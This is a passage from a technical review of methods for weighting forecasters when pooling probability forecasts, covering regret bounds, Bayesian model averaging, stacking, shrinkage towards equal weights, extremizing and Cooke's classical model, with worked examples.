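The guarantee holds even when questions are related, but the benchmark is then less informative. If ten outcomes share one cause, the best score may come from one lucky guess, and matching it is little evidence of accuracy on the next ten questions. The guarantee also requires each question to resolve before the next forecast is due. If a panel has to forecast ten questions before the first resolves, all ten forecasts will use equal weights, and the limit on regret no longer applies.

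### Success-based weights for other scores

Philosophers have used similar results to argue for weighting forecasters by past success. The argument begins with David Hume's problem of induction, which is that the past success of learning from experience can't show that it will keep succeeding unless one already trusts learning from experience. Gerhard Schurz answers by applying induction to the forecasters instead of the events, which he calls meta-induction. *Meta-Induction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Thorn and Schurz, 2012) explains that this guarantees forecasts that are, in the long run, about as good as those of the best forecaster whose predictions are available, but doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

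Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz (2018) apply this to pooling in *Meta-inductive Probability Aggregation and Optimal Scoring*. They propose basing the weights on past success, since some widely accepted conditions on combining probabilities lead to a linear pool but leave its weights open. Their result covers any loss between 0 and 1 that is convex, meaning that the loss of a weighted average never exceeds the weighted average of the losses. The case for success-based weights therefore doesn't depend on choosing the Brier score.

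The method weights each forecaster in proportion to how far her average score is ahead of the method's own, and gives no weight to anyone who is behind it. The weights are equal at the start and whenever the method is ahead of everyone. After t questions, the method's average loss exceeds that of the best of n forecasters by at most √(n/t).

In the example above, this method is less cautious than exponential weights. Its first forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25. Only the optimist has done better, so she gets all the weight for the second question. The second forecast is therefore 80%, but the answer is no, so it scores 0.64. For the third question the weights are 26%, 48% and 26%, which gives a forecast of 50% again. The total score is 1.14, compared with 0.87 for exponential weights and 0.75 for the plain average.

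This is consistent with the guarantee. With ten forecasters and ten questions, √(n/t) is 1, the largest possible difference between two scores, so the limit excludes no possible result. The limit falls to 0.25 at 16 questions per forecaster and to 0.02 at 2,500. For ten forecasters, a limit of 0.02 therefore takes 25,000 questions, compared with 58 under Vovk and Zhdanov's guarantee. The first guarantee needs more questions because it covers all convex losses and so cannot use the curvature of the Brier score.

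Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz also describe an exponential version with a limit of √(3.125 × (ln n)/t) for n forecasters after t questions. This limit grows much more slowly with the number of forecasters, but for ten forecasters it is still 0.85 after ten questions and takes about 18,000 questions to fall to 0.02. The philosophical argument is about the long run and gives little support to success-based weights over the first few questions.

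Thorn and Schurz also discuss imitating whichever forecaster has the best record so far. If one forecaster takes a permanent lead at question 50, the imitator's average score after 100 questions can still be worse than the leader's by as much as 0.5. If the lead keeps changing, there may be no useful limit on this gap. They describe a worst case in which forecasters are right except when someone is imitating them.

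If members of a group start to copy the leader, the spread of their forecasts shrinks, and so does the benefit of averaging. An organiser who collects independent forecasts and weights them afterwards avoids this problem, but it could arise if the organiser published the weights while the forecasters were still working.

### Learning weights for a logarithmic pool

The methods above set weights for a linear pool or something close to it. The pool that matches the log score is the logarithmic pool. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, 2021) shows that each suitable score has a matching pool, which guarantees the largest gain over trusting a forecaster picked at random. This gain is the same whatever the outcome.

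For the Brier score this is the linear pool, and for the log score it is the logarithmic pool. If two forecasters give 10% and 50%, the logarithmic pool gives 25%, and its log score is 0.11 better than the mean of their log scores whether or not the event happens. The linear pool gives 30%, and its log score is better than that mean by 0.29 if the event happens but by only 0.04 if it doesn't.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, study how to learn weights for the logarithmic pool. They first show that no useful guarantee is possible for arbitrary forecasts. Suppose two forecasters start with equal weight and face 20 questions. On the first question, the first forecaster gives a probability of e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, to the outcome that occurs, while the second gives it 50%. The pool gives it a probability of about e⁻¹⁰ and loses 10 points on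 the log score, compared with 0.69 for the second forecaster. If the second forecaster is perfect on the other 19 questions, the pool cannot make up the difference. With T questions and a first forecast of e⁻ᵀ, the regret grows in proportion to T.

They therefore assume, like Lin and Chen, that every forecaster is reliable. Disastrous forecasts are then rare, because events to which a forecaster gives a probability of one in a million happen only once in a million such forecasts. The proof also works for somewhat unreliable forecasters if none of them understates a probability by more than some constant factor.

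Under this assumption, Neyman and Roughgarden give a method whose expected regret grows no faster than √T × ln T. Regret is measured against the best fixed set of weights in hindsight, which is a harder standard than the best single forecaster and includes equal weights as one option. The method starts with equal weights and, after each question, shifts weight towards the forecasters for whom a little more weight would have improved the pool's log score. It must set the weights before seeing the next forecasts, since otherwise it could choose weights that imitate some other kind of pool.

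The guarantee is not useful for the first few questions. It applies only when the number of questions, T, is large, and its bound on expected regret is more than 264 × √T × ln T, before allowing for the number of forecasters. Even over a million questions, the bound is more than 3.6 points per question, while a forecast of 50% never loses more than about 0.69.

For ten forecasters and 100 yes-or-no questions, the method's prescribed step size is about 0.0002, so the weights would hardly move from 10% each. In practice, the method would be an equal-weight logarithmic pool over those 100 questions. That may be a sensible choice, but the guarantee doesn't show that it is.

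### Regret to the best and regret to the average

A combination can match the best forecaster and still be worse than the equal-weight average. In the earlier example, two forecasters typically miss the true probability by 20 and 24.5 percentage points on questions near even odds. The better one has an expected Brier score of 0.29, while the equal-weight average has 0.275. After ten questions, exponential weighting has an expected score of about 0.284 with a learning rate of 2 and about 0.276 with a rate of ½. Both are worse than equal weights, and more data moves the score toward 0.29, because the method eventually puts nearly all the weight on the better forecaster.

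Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008), in *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, study a related problem in which each forecaster receives a gain between 0 and 1 on each question, and the combination receives the weighted average of these gains. In an example with two forecasters, one gains 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while the other gains 0, 1, 0, 1. After an even number of questions T, each has a total gain of T/2, so the best, worst and average totals are identical. Equal weights would also give T/2.

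Exponential weights score lower than equal weights here, even though the two forecasters are equally good. Each time the first forecaster gains, the method raises her weight just before the second forecaster's turn. With a learning rate of 0.1, her weight rises from 50% to 52.5%, so the method scores 0.475 on the next question instead of 0.5. The total loss is 1.25 points over 100 questions, and 12.5 points over 10,000 questions with the learning rate lowered to 0.01 to suit the longer sequence. It grows with the square root of the number of questions.

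A lower learning rate reduces this loss but makes the method slower to follow a forecaster who really is better. Even-Dar and colleagues study methods, including exponential weights, whose weights on two forecasters depend only on the difference between their total gains. They prove that for these methods, the regret to the best forecaster multiplied by the regret to the average is at least of order T in the worst case.

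The proof uses ρ, the number of questions a method needs before it gives two-thirds of the weight to a forecaster who always wins. The method loses about ρ/3 points to her in the meantime. But if her weight rises from one-half to two-thirds in ρ questions, at least one question must raise it by 1/(6ρ) or more. On a sequence that moves her weight back and forth across that step, the method loses at least 1/(6ρ) points to the average every two questions. Over 100 questions, a method with ρ = 5 can lose about 1.7 points to the best forecaster on one sequence and 1.5 to the average on another. With ρ = 20, these losses become 6.7 and 0.25.

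Two methods avoid most of this trade-off by comparing the forecasters directly with the average. The first, Phased Aggression, splits the weight between the equal-weight average and an ordinary learning method whose regret to the best forecaster is at most R. The learning method starts with 1/R of the weight. Each time the best forecaster's gains in the current phase exceed the average's by 2R, the learning method restarts and its share doubles.

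The learning method can lose at most R points in a phase, so with a share of 1/R in the first phase, it can lower the combination's score by at most one point. When a phase ends, the combination has gained at least as many points relative to the average as it could have lost in that phase. These gains offset the larger possible loss in the next phase, so the regret to the average never exceeds one point. The regret to the best forecaster is at most 2R(log₂ R + 1), somewhat more than the learning method would have had alone.

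Over the first few questions, Phased Aggression is almost the same as equal weights. If R is 16, which is roughly √(T ln N) for ten forecasters and 110 questions, the learning method controls about 6% of the weight until the best forecaster is 32 points ahead of the average. Building that lead takes at least 32 questions, because no one can gain more than one point per question. With typical differences in Brier scores, it would take far longer.

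The second method, D-Prod, adds the average as a special forecaster and gives it nearly all the starting weight. After each question it multiplies every other forecaster's weight by 1 + η × (her gain − the average gain), and the special forecaster's weight stays the same. For ten forecasters and 100 questions, the prescribed η is 0.15, and the average starts with 85% of the weight and each forecaster with 1.5%. A forecaster who beats the average by 0.1 on each of the first ten questions reaches only about 1.8%. D-Prod also keeps the regret to the average below a constant, but its regret to the best forecaster is slightly larger.

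Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any method whose regret to the best forecaster is of order √T must also have regret to the average of order √T in the worst case. Their two methods avoid this only because their regret to the best forecaster grows slightly faster than √T.

The "average" in these results is the mean of the forecasters' gains, which corresponds to the mean of their Brier scores, not to the Brier score of their averaged forecast. The averaged forecast scores better than that mean by the spread of the individual forecasts, an identity that Thorn and Schurz trace to work by Krogh and Vedelsby in 1995. A combination with a guarantee relative to the mean score can therefore still score much worse than the averaged forecast.

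Vovk and Zhdanov's method can fall well behind the plain average, as the example of the optimist and the sceptic shows. If the forecaster who always says 50% is removed and the outcomes alternate between yes and no, the Brier scores of the optimist and the sceptic average 0.34 on every question, while their averaged forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Vovk and Zhdanov's method says 50% before each yes and about 65% before each no. It therefore does 0.17 points worse than the plain average over every two questions, or 85 points worse over 1,000. Its guarantee still holds because both forecasters do even worse.

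### The averaged forecast as an extra forecaster

The remedy is to add the averaged forecast as an extra forecaster with half the starting weight and split the other half equally among the N real forecasters. The earlier proof works for any starting weights, and Reid and colleagues prove a general version. The regret to a forecaster who starts with weight π is at most (1/η) ln(1/π), so the larger a forecaster's starting weight, the less the weighted forecast can fall behind that forecaster.

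Suppose the averaged forecast is added as an extra forecaster with half the starting weight, and the N real forecasters share the other half equally. With the Brier score and a learning rate of 2, the regret to the averaged forecast is at most (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 points in total, however many forecasters or questions there are. The regret to the best real forecaster is at most (ln 2N)/2. Including the averaged forecast raises this second limit by about 0.35 points for any N, for example from 2.30 to 2.65 with 100 forecasters.

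In the alternating example, the averaged forecast now gains weight after every pair of questions because it scores better than both the optimist and the sceptic. The method's forecast for questions that resolve no starts at 57% and moves back towards 50%. Its total shortfall against the plain average levels off at about 0.33 points, just inside the limit, instead of growing by 0.17 every two questions.

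Even-Dar and colleagues point out that adding the average as a third forecaster doesn't help in their example, because the combination receives an average of the forecasters' gains and so the average can never do better than both. Under the Brier score, the average can do better than both forecasters. Even-Dar and colleagues left open whether their trade-off would persist if the combined forecast were scored by squared error. The calculation above shows that, for the Brier score, a method can keep both regrets below fixed limits.

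The starting weight can be higher than one-half. The table shows the limits for 100 forecasters.

| Starting weight on the averaged forecast | Limit on regret to the averaged forecast | Limit on regret to the best forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 2.65 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 3.45 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 4.61 |

Over ten questions, a starting weight of 50% on the plain average limits the regret to that average to 0.035 per question, which is still more than the 0.02 difference between the two forecasters in the earlier example. A starting weight of 90% lowers that limit to 0.005. The limit on total regret to the best forecaster rises to 3.45, but it was already too loose to be of much use over ten questions. When few questions have resolved, a high starting weight on the average therefore gives up little.

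Giving the equal-weight average a large starting weight also prevents one lucky forecaster from dominating the combined forecast early. With 100 forecasters and a starting weight of 50% on the average, each forecaster starts with 0.5%. To match the average's weight, a forecaster has to beat its total score by (ln 100)/2, or 2.3 points. If she gains 0.02 points on the average per question, this takes about 115 questions. With a starting weight of 90% on the average, she needs a lead of 3.4 points, or about 170 questions.

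These limits require Vovk and Zhdanov's rule for the combined forecast. Using the plain weighted average instead, with a learning rate of ½, makes the limits four times as large. In that case, with a starting weight of 90% on the averaged forecast, the regret relative to that forecast is at most 0.21 points, or 0.021 per question over ten questions.

The same approach works for other equal-weight pools. An organiser who can't decide between the plain average, the median and the logarithmic pool could give each a starting weight of 30% and leave 10% for the individual forecasters. The regret to each pool would be at most (ln(1/0.3))/2, or 0.60 points. As questions resolve, the weights could gradually shift towards one of the pools, without anyone having to identify the best forecaster.

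## How Bayesian methods learn weights from a prior

With the methods in the last section, the organiser has to choose the starting weights and often the learning rate. Bayesian methods derive both from explicit assumptions. The organiser states a prior, which describes her beliefs about the forecasters before any question resolves, and updates it with each outcome.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging treats each forecaster as a hypothesis and calculates how probable each hypothesis is, given the outcomes so far. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the rule that a forecaster's weight is proportional to her starting weight times the joint probability she gave to those outcomes. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the individual forecasts.

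Bayesian updating is exponential weights with the log score and a learning rate of 1. A forecaster who gave probability p to the outcome that occurred has a loss of −ln p, so exponential weights multiplies her weight by exp(ln p) = p.

Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to each of five events, another gives 60%, and all five happen. If the events are independent, the first forecaster gave this result a probability of 0.8⁵ = 0.328 and the second gave it 0.6⁵ = 0.078. If the forecasters started with equal weights, the first forecaster's weight rises to 0.328/(0.328 + 0.078) = 0.81. If instead the events were certain to all happen or all not happen, they count as one event, and the first forecaster's weight rises only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57.

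Most related questions fall between independence and perfect correlation. If every pair of the five has a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of questions is 2.3. Using 2.3 as the exponent instead of 5 gives the first forecaster a weight of 0.66. This rough correction is equivalent to lowering the learning rate from 1 to 0.45. If the two forecasters again gave 80% and 60% to a sixth event, the combined forecast would be 76% under independence, 73% with the correction and 71% if the five events count as one. Equal weights would give 70%.

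### Why one forecaster ends up with all the weight

In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, Minka (2002) describes Bayesian model averaging as a soft form of model selection. The method assumes that exactly one hypothesis produced all the data, and it spreads weight across hypotheses only while it is uncertain which one did. With enough data, nearly all the weight goes to a single hypothesis, even if the best two have error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

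That is the right result if one forecaster's probabilities are the true ones. Minka's counterexample has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to the class if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle alone is an imperfect guide to the class, but a majority vote of the three is always right. Bayesian model averaging gets worse with more data here, because it moves away from equal weights and towards the circle that fits slightly better than the others.

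Yao and colleagues describe the general case, in which none of the candidates is true and the weight ends up on the one closest to the truth. For forecasters, that is the one with the best expected log score. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2020) therefore object, in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, that Bayesian model averaging ultimately fails to average.

With few questions, the weight can also concentrate on whoever was lucky. Suppose the optimist always says 80%, the sceptic always says 20%, and every event really has an even chance. Equal weights then give the correct forecast of 50%. Under Bayesian model averaging, each yes multiplies the ratio of the optimist's weight to the sceptic's by 4, and each no divides it by 4. After six yeses and four noes, the optimist has 94% of the weight and the next forecast is 76%. Ten questions have a 75% chance of producing a result other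 than five of each, and any such result gives one of the two at least 94% of the weight.

### Learning a combination

Minka's remedy is to keep Bayesian updating but apply it to combinations of forecasters. In the example, each hypothesis is now a possible weight on the optimist between 0 and 1, and all weights start out equally probable. After six yeses and four noes, the average weight on the optimist is 62% and the next forecast is 57%. In the circles example, this approach converges on the equal vote.

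Stacking picks the combination that would have scored best on past data, usually with weights that add up to one and are never negative. When the candidates are statistical models, the analyst has to test each model on data that wasn't used to fit it. Forecasts made before the outcome don't need this step. After six yeses and four noes, stacking gives the optimist a weight of 67%, so that the pooled forecast matches the observed frequency of 60%.

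Yao and colleagues compared Bayesian model averaging with stacking on data from a bell curve centred on 3.4, using eight candidate curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian model averaging converged on the curve centred on 3, while stacking mixed several curves and predicted better except in extremely small samples. With the sample fixed at 15 data points, they then added more copies of the curve centred on 4. The copies received more weight under Bayesian model averaging and made its predictions worse, but had practically no effect on stacking. An organiser who gives equal starting weights to several versions of one AI system could run into the same problem.

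Stacking is unstable when few questions have resolved. After one question resolves yes, it gives the optimist all the weight. After ten questions that were each equally likely to resolve yes or no, there is still an 11% chance that it gives all the weight to either the optimist or the sceptic.

Diebold and colleagues stabilise the weights by penalising unequal weights. One version adds λ times the sum of the logarithms of the weights to the pool's total log score, where λ sets the penalty's strength. They show that this penalty is equivalent to a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior for quantities that add up to one. After a single yes, the optimist would get 62% of the weight with λ = 1 and 53% with λ = 5.

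They tested these methods in simulations with 20 forecasters and 20 past outcomes. The table gives average log scores, where higher is better.

| Group of 20 forecasters | Equal weights | Stacking | Stacking with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally well informed | −1.15 | −1.31 | −1.15 |
| Half with much noisier information | −1.64 | −1.29 | −1.19 |

Stacking did worse than equal weights when forecasters were equally skilled, and better when half of them had five times as much noise in their information. A penalty helped in both cases, but Diebold and colleagues chose its strength in hindsight, so an organiser, who must choose it in advance, would probably do less well.

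On real forecasts of eurozone inflation, stacking beat equal weights with a record of only 20 quarters. Its average log score over 75 quarters was −1.88, compared with −1.98 for equal weights and −2.02 for the best individual forecaster. This is one of the better results for estimated weights on a short record, but finding skilled forecasters may have contributed little to it. Stacking could also put weight on an artificial forecaster that gave every range of inflation the same probability. From 2008 on, the estimated weights mainly moved probability from the centre to the extremes, which corrected the group's shared overconfidence. Each forecast also covered 11 ranges of inflation, so one outcome could provide more information than the answer to a yes-or-no question.

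### How much of a measured lead to believe

A hierarchical model describes how skill varies across the whole group and uses this to judge each member's record. Suppose forecasters' true average Brier scores vary around the group's mean with a standard deviation of 0.03. Suppose also that luck on a single question moves a forecaster's score relative to the group with a standard deviation of 0.15. After n independent questions, the luck in her average has a variance of 0.15²/n. If skill and luck both follow normal distributions, the share of her measured lead that we should expect to be real is

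0.03² / (0.03² + 0.15²/n) = n/(n + 25).

The 25 is the square of 0.15/0.03. The share is 0.29 after ten questions, 0.5 after 25 and 0.8 after 100.

Both standard deviations are assumptions, and the answer depends strongly on them.

| Standard deviation of true skill | Standard deviation of luck per question | Share after 10 questions | After 25 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
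| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If the questions are correlated, n should be the effective number of questions. At a correlation of 0.3, that number is at most 3⅓, so under the original assumptions the share cannot exceed 0.12, however many questions resolve.

The model also accounts for luck in the top forecaster's score. With 100 forecasters and ten independent questions, the leader's average Brier score will typically be about 0.14 better than the group's mean, but the leader's expected true lead is only 0.04.

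We can convert one forecaster's expected lead over another into a weight using the identity for the Brier score of an average. Let D be the mean squared difference between the two forecasters' probabilities, and let G be how much lower we expect the first forecaster's Brier score to be than the second's. The weight on the first forecaster that minimizes the expected Brier score of the average is ½ + G/(2D), limited to the range from 0 to 1. We can compute D from the forecasts alone, so only estimating G requires outcomes.

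For example, suppose two forecasters differ by 20 percentage points on every question, so that D is 0.04, and the first has a measured lead of 0.03. If none of this lead were due to luck, her weight would be 88%. Allowing for luck reduces her weight to 61% if the lead comes from ten questions, 69% if it comes from 25 and 80% if it comes from 100. After ten questions, an organiser who keeps equal weights can expect to lose only about 0.0005 points per question.

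### Shrinking weights towards equality

Equal weights are the right starting point if the forecasters are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names would not change the organiser's beliefs. The forecasters may still differ greatly in skill, as long as the organiser has no idea who is better.

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, use a prior in which every forecaster has the same expected error variance and every pair of forecasters has the same correlation. The prior counts as much as α past outcomes. Their method averages the inverse of the prior's covariance matrix with the inverse of the covariance matrix estimated from n real outcomes, weighting them in the ratio α to n.

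Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, with estimated variances of 1 and 2 after 20 outcomes, and the prior gives both a variance of 1.5. The estimates alone would give the first forecaster a weight of 67%. Her weight falls to 59% with α = 20 and to 53% with α = 100, and the combination approaches the plain average as α grows.

Clemen and Winkler tested this on forecasts of US gross national product from four economic models. The models forecast two measures of growth up to four quarters ahead, which gave eight series with about 45 outcomes each. Weights estimated from the last 20 outcomes without a prior had a higher mean squared error than the plain average in seven of the eight series.

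The models' errors were highly correlated (0.82 to 0.96), so small changes in the estimates produced extreme weights. In one case, with weights based on only five outcomes, the models forecast growth of 3.3% to 8.5%, but the weighted combination forecast −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%. The exchangeable prior removed most of this instability and did about as well overall as the plain average.

Diebold and Pauly (1990), in *The use of prior information in forecast combination*, estimate from the data how strongly to shrink the weights. In their example, also on US gross national product, heavy shrinkage worked best. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* derives the best amount of shrinkage by balancing estimation error against the bias from ignoring real differences between forecasters.

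If an organiser has good reason to treat some forecasters differently, Clemen and Winkler suggest assuming exchangeability only within groups of the same type, such as economic models or human judges. A panel on AI could treat domain experts, superforecasters and AI systems as three groups. The organiser would then need a prior for the differences between groups, but could estimate each group's accuracy from its members' pooled forecasts. Pooling helps less if the members of a group tend to make the same mistakes.

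### When forecasters have different information

A weighted average with nonnegative weights that sum to one always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. The best combined forecast can lie outside that range when forecasters have different evidence, which is the reason for extremizing. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each correctly puts the probability that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3.

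If the two forecasters watched the same toss, the combined probability that the coin is two-headed is also 2/3. If they watched separate tosses, the evidence for the two-headed coin is twice as strong and the combined probability is 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the organiser needs to know or assume how much information the forecasters share. Weights that add up to one cannot turn two forecasts of 2/3 into 4/5.

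Satopää and colleagues turn this into a general model. Many small pieces of evidence count for or against an event, and the event happens if their sum is positive. In the simplest version, each of N forecasters sees a fraction δ of the evidence, and any two share a fraction λ of what they see. The base rate is 50%.

To combine the forecasts, the model converts each one into a probit, the point on a standard normal curve with that much probability below it. It then averages the probits and multiplies the result by

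γ × √((1 − δ)/(1 − γδ)), where γ = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ).

γ has the same formula as the effective number of questions, but applied to forecasters. Suppose five forecasters each see 10% of the evidence and their average probit corresponds to 60%. The combined forecast is 60% if they all see the same evidence, 62% if they share 80% of it, 67% if they share half and 96% if they share none.

This version gives every forecaster the same influence and only changes how far to extremize. A fuller version lets the amount of information differ between forecasters, so it also gives them different weights. But estimating what each forecaster knows generally requires forecasts on many events.

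The simple version needs no outcomes. Better-informed forecasters tend to be further from 50%, and forecasters with the same information tend to agree. Satopää and colleagues use these two patterns to estimate δ and λ from the forecasts for a single event. This assumes the forecasters are reliable. If they are overconfident, the method will overestimate how much they know and extremize too much.

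They tested the method on forecasts by 44 superforecasters for 123 geopolitical events. Its Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.132 for the plain average and 0.128 for the logarithmic pool. If the method and the plain average typically differed by five percentage points, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores due to luck could be as high as 0.0045. The method's lead of 0.009 over the plain average would then be about two standard deviations.

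The questions may also have suited the method. The model assumes a base rate of 50%, so it pushes a forecast of 30% down instead of up, as in the earlier rain example. Only 23 of the 123 events (19%) happened, and when most answers are no, pushing low forecasts lower will often improve the score for reasons unrelated to shared information.

*Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* presents a later method that handles disagreement more cautiously. When forecasts are more spread out than differences in evidence would explain, the method treats part of the disagreement as noise. On four years of forecasts from a US intelligence tournament, its Brier score was about 20% better than that of the plain average. Almost all of the gain came from better calibration, meaning its probabilities matched the observed frequencies more closely. For an organiser with few resolved questions,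 this could be more useful than any gain from choosing between forecasters.

How much to extremize still depends on the group. Satopää and colleagues note that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, probably because the members know a great deal and share it with one another. In Satopää and colleagues' model, the average needs more extremizing when people research a question separately.

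*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) models forecasters' skill and shared information together, for cases with little training data. The model includes a prior for the event and measures of each forecaster's bias, calibration and accuracy, and of the dependence between forecasters. It yields a weighted logarithmic pool and needs only the forecasters' relative accuracy. But someone still has to supply these inputs when the record is too short to estimate them.

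### Does the prior do all the work?

One objection is that Bayesian weights after ten questions mostly reflect the organiser's assumptions. In the table of skill assumptions, the share of a forecaster's lead to treat as real skill after ten questions ranges from 0.04 to 0.53. An organiser who favoured the current leader could choose a prior that gave that forecaster most of the weight.

The objection is correct about how much the prior matters, but the alternatives also rest on assumptions. In the skill model, weighting two forecasters equally amounts to assuming that skill doesn't vary, and taking measured leads at face value amounts to assuming that it varies so much that luck is negligible. The question is therefore how much harm a wrong prior does.

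Suppose the correct share of a lead to believe is s*, but the organiser uses s. If the weights stay between 0 and 1, the formula for the best weight implies that the expected Brier score differs from that of equal weights by an amount proportional to s²/s* − 2s. A negative difference is an improvement, so the organiser does better than equal weights whenever s is less than twice s*. For example, an organiser who assumes that skill varies by 0.03 will use a share of 0.29 after ten questions. If skill really varies by 0.02, the correct share is 0.15, and she will still do very slightly better than equal weights.

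For two forecasters whose forecasts differ by 20 percentage points, using a share of 0.29 improves the expected Brier score by about 0.003 if the assumed variation in skill of 0.03 is correct. If skill varies by 0.05, the improvement is about 0.01. If skill doesn't differ, the expected score gets worse by about 0.002.

A cautious organiser could halve the share she thinks is correct. If her original estimate was right, she keeps three-quarters of the improvement. She still beats equal weights as long as the correct share is more than a quarter of her original estimate.

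Clemen and Winkler's results support this reply. They varied α, the strength of the prior, from 4 to 100, and the mean squared error never changed by more than about 16% in any of the eight series. More shrinkage reduced the error in seven of them, though negligibly in one. For Bayesian model averaging, the limit on regret that Reid and colleagues prove also caps the damage from poor starting weights.

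The group's scores can also help set the prior. If skill has a standard deviation of 0.03 and ten independent questions have resolved, the forecasters' average scores should have a variance of 0.00315, compared with 0.00225 if they differed only by luck. With 100 forecasters, the measured variance has a standard error of about 0.00045, so the difference is just large enough to detect. With ten forecasters, the standard error is about 0.0015, which is larger than the difference, so the scores are almost useless for estimating how much skill varies.

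This estimate fails if the questions share a cause. Suppose half of a panel expects fast AI progress, the other half expects slow progress, and one new model determines the answers to all ten questions. Their scores will differ widely even if everyone is equally skilled, and the organiser will conclude that skill varies a lot and shrink the weights too little. Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this, because they all answer the same ten questions. The organiser needs evidence about skill from outside these questions.

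## Expert panels weighted by calibration questions and other signs of skill

An organiser who can't wait for the target questions to resolve can ask the panel other questions, whose answers she already has or will soon have, and weight the experts by how well they answer. Roger Cooke's classical model sets weights this way, and panels on nuclear safety, volcanoes and public health have used it since the 1990s. Other methods set weights without outcomes, using signs of skill such as the reasons people give, their agreement with one another or their results on a short test.

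### How the classical model sets weights

Panels that use the classical model usually estimate quantities. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles, which bound her 90% range. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe a panel on food-borne illness that answered 14 calibration questions. One question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200.

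Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. After N calibration questions, let sᵢ be the share of true answers that fell in interval i, and pᵢ the probability of that interval. The organiser calculates

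2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

which is zero if the shares match the probabilities and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large, approximated with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table gives examples for ten questions.

| True answers below the 5th percentile | Between the 5th percentile and the median | Between the median and the 95th percentile | Above the 95th percentile | Calibration score |
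|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Ten questions are enough to expose severe overconfidence. If an expert's 90% ranges capture 90% of the answers, she misses four or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. If they capture half, she misses that many 83% of the time. But they don't reliably rank well-calibrated experts. A perfectly calibrated expert could land in either of the first two rows by chance, and the scores in those rows differ by a factor of almost three.

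The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are, whether or not they contain the true answer. It compares her probabilities with an even spread over the full range of the panel's answers, extended slightly at both ends. If she gives interval i probability pᵢ and the interval takes up a share uᵢ of that range, her score on the question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/uᵢ). For a range of 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one whose percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

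Each expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her average information score. If the expert with the wider ranges is in the top row of the table and the other is in the bottom row, their products are 0.19 and 0.002. The first expert gets 99% of the weight, although her ranges are three times as wide.

Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. Cooke's theory requires a cutoff so that, in the long run, experts get the best score by reporting what they believe. The organiser combines the remaining experts' probability distributions in a weighted linear pool, and chooses the cutoff that gives this pool the highest product of calibration and information on the calibration questions. In a common variant, the organiser calculates the information score separately for each question, so experts count for less on questions where they give a wide range.

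*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. Each panel had between 4 and 21 experts and between 7 and 17 calibration questions, and about half had exactly ten questions. The best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst's. In the larger collection that Cooke and colleagues studied, about three-quarters of the 530 experts scored below 0.05. With differences this large, the method can do well just by excluding the most overconfident experts.

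### Tests on questions held back

When Colson and Cooke tested performance weights on the same calibration questions used to set them, the weights scored better than equal weights in 32 of 33 panels. A fair test requires different questions, but the target questions rarely resolve, so researchers set the weights using some of the calibration questions and score the pooled forecast on the rest.

In 2008, Robert Clemen tested performance weights by leaving out one question at a time, recalculating the weights and scoring the weighted pool on the omitted question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to performance weights would occur about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 panels and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but the advantage was no longer significant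 with 40 panels.

Colson and Cooke object that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Their example amounts to Bayesian model averaging of the earlier optimist and sceptic, who now give 80% and 20% to heads on each toss of a coin. After five heads and five tails, the two have equal weight. Leaving out one tail gives the optimist four times the sceptic's weight, so the pooled forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Leaving out a head favours the sceptic by the same ratio, so the missing head also gets only 32%.

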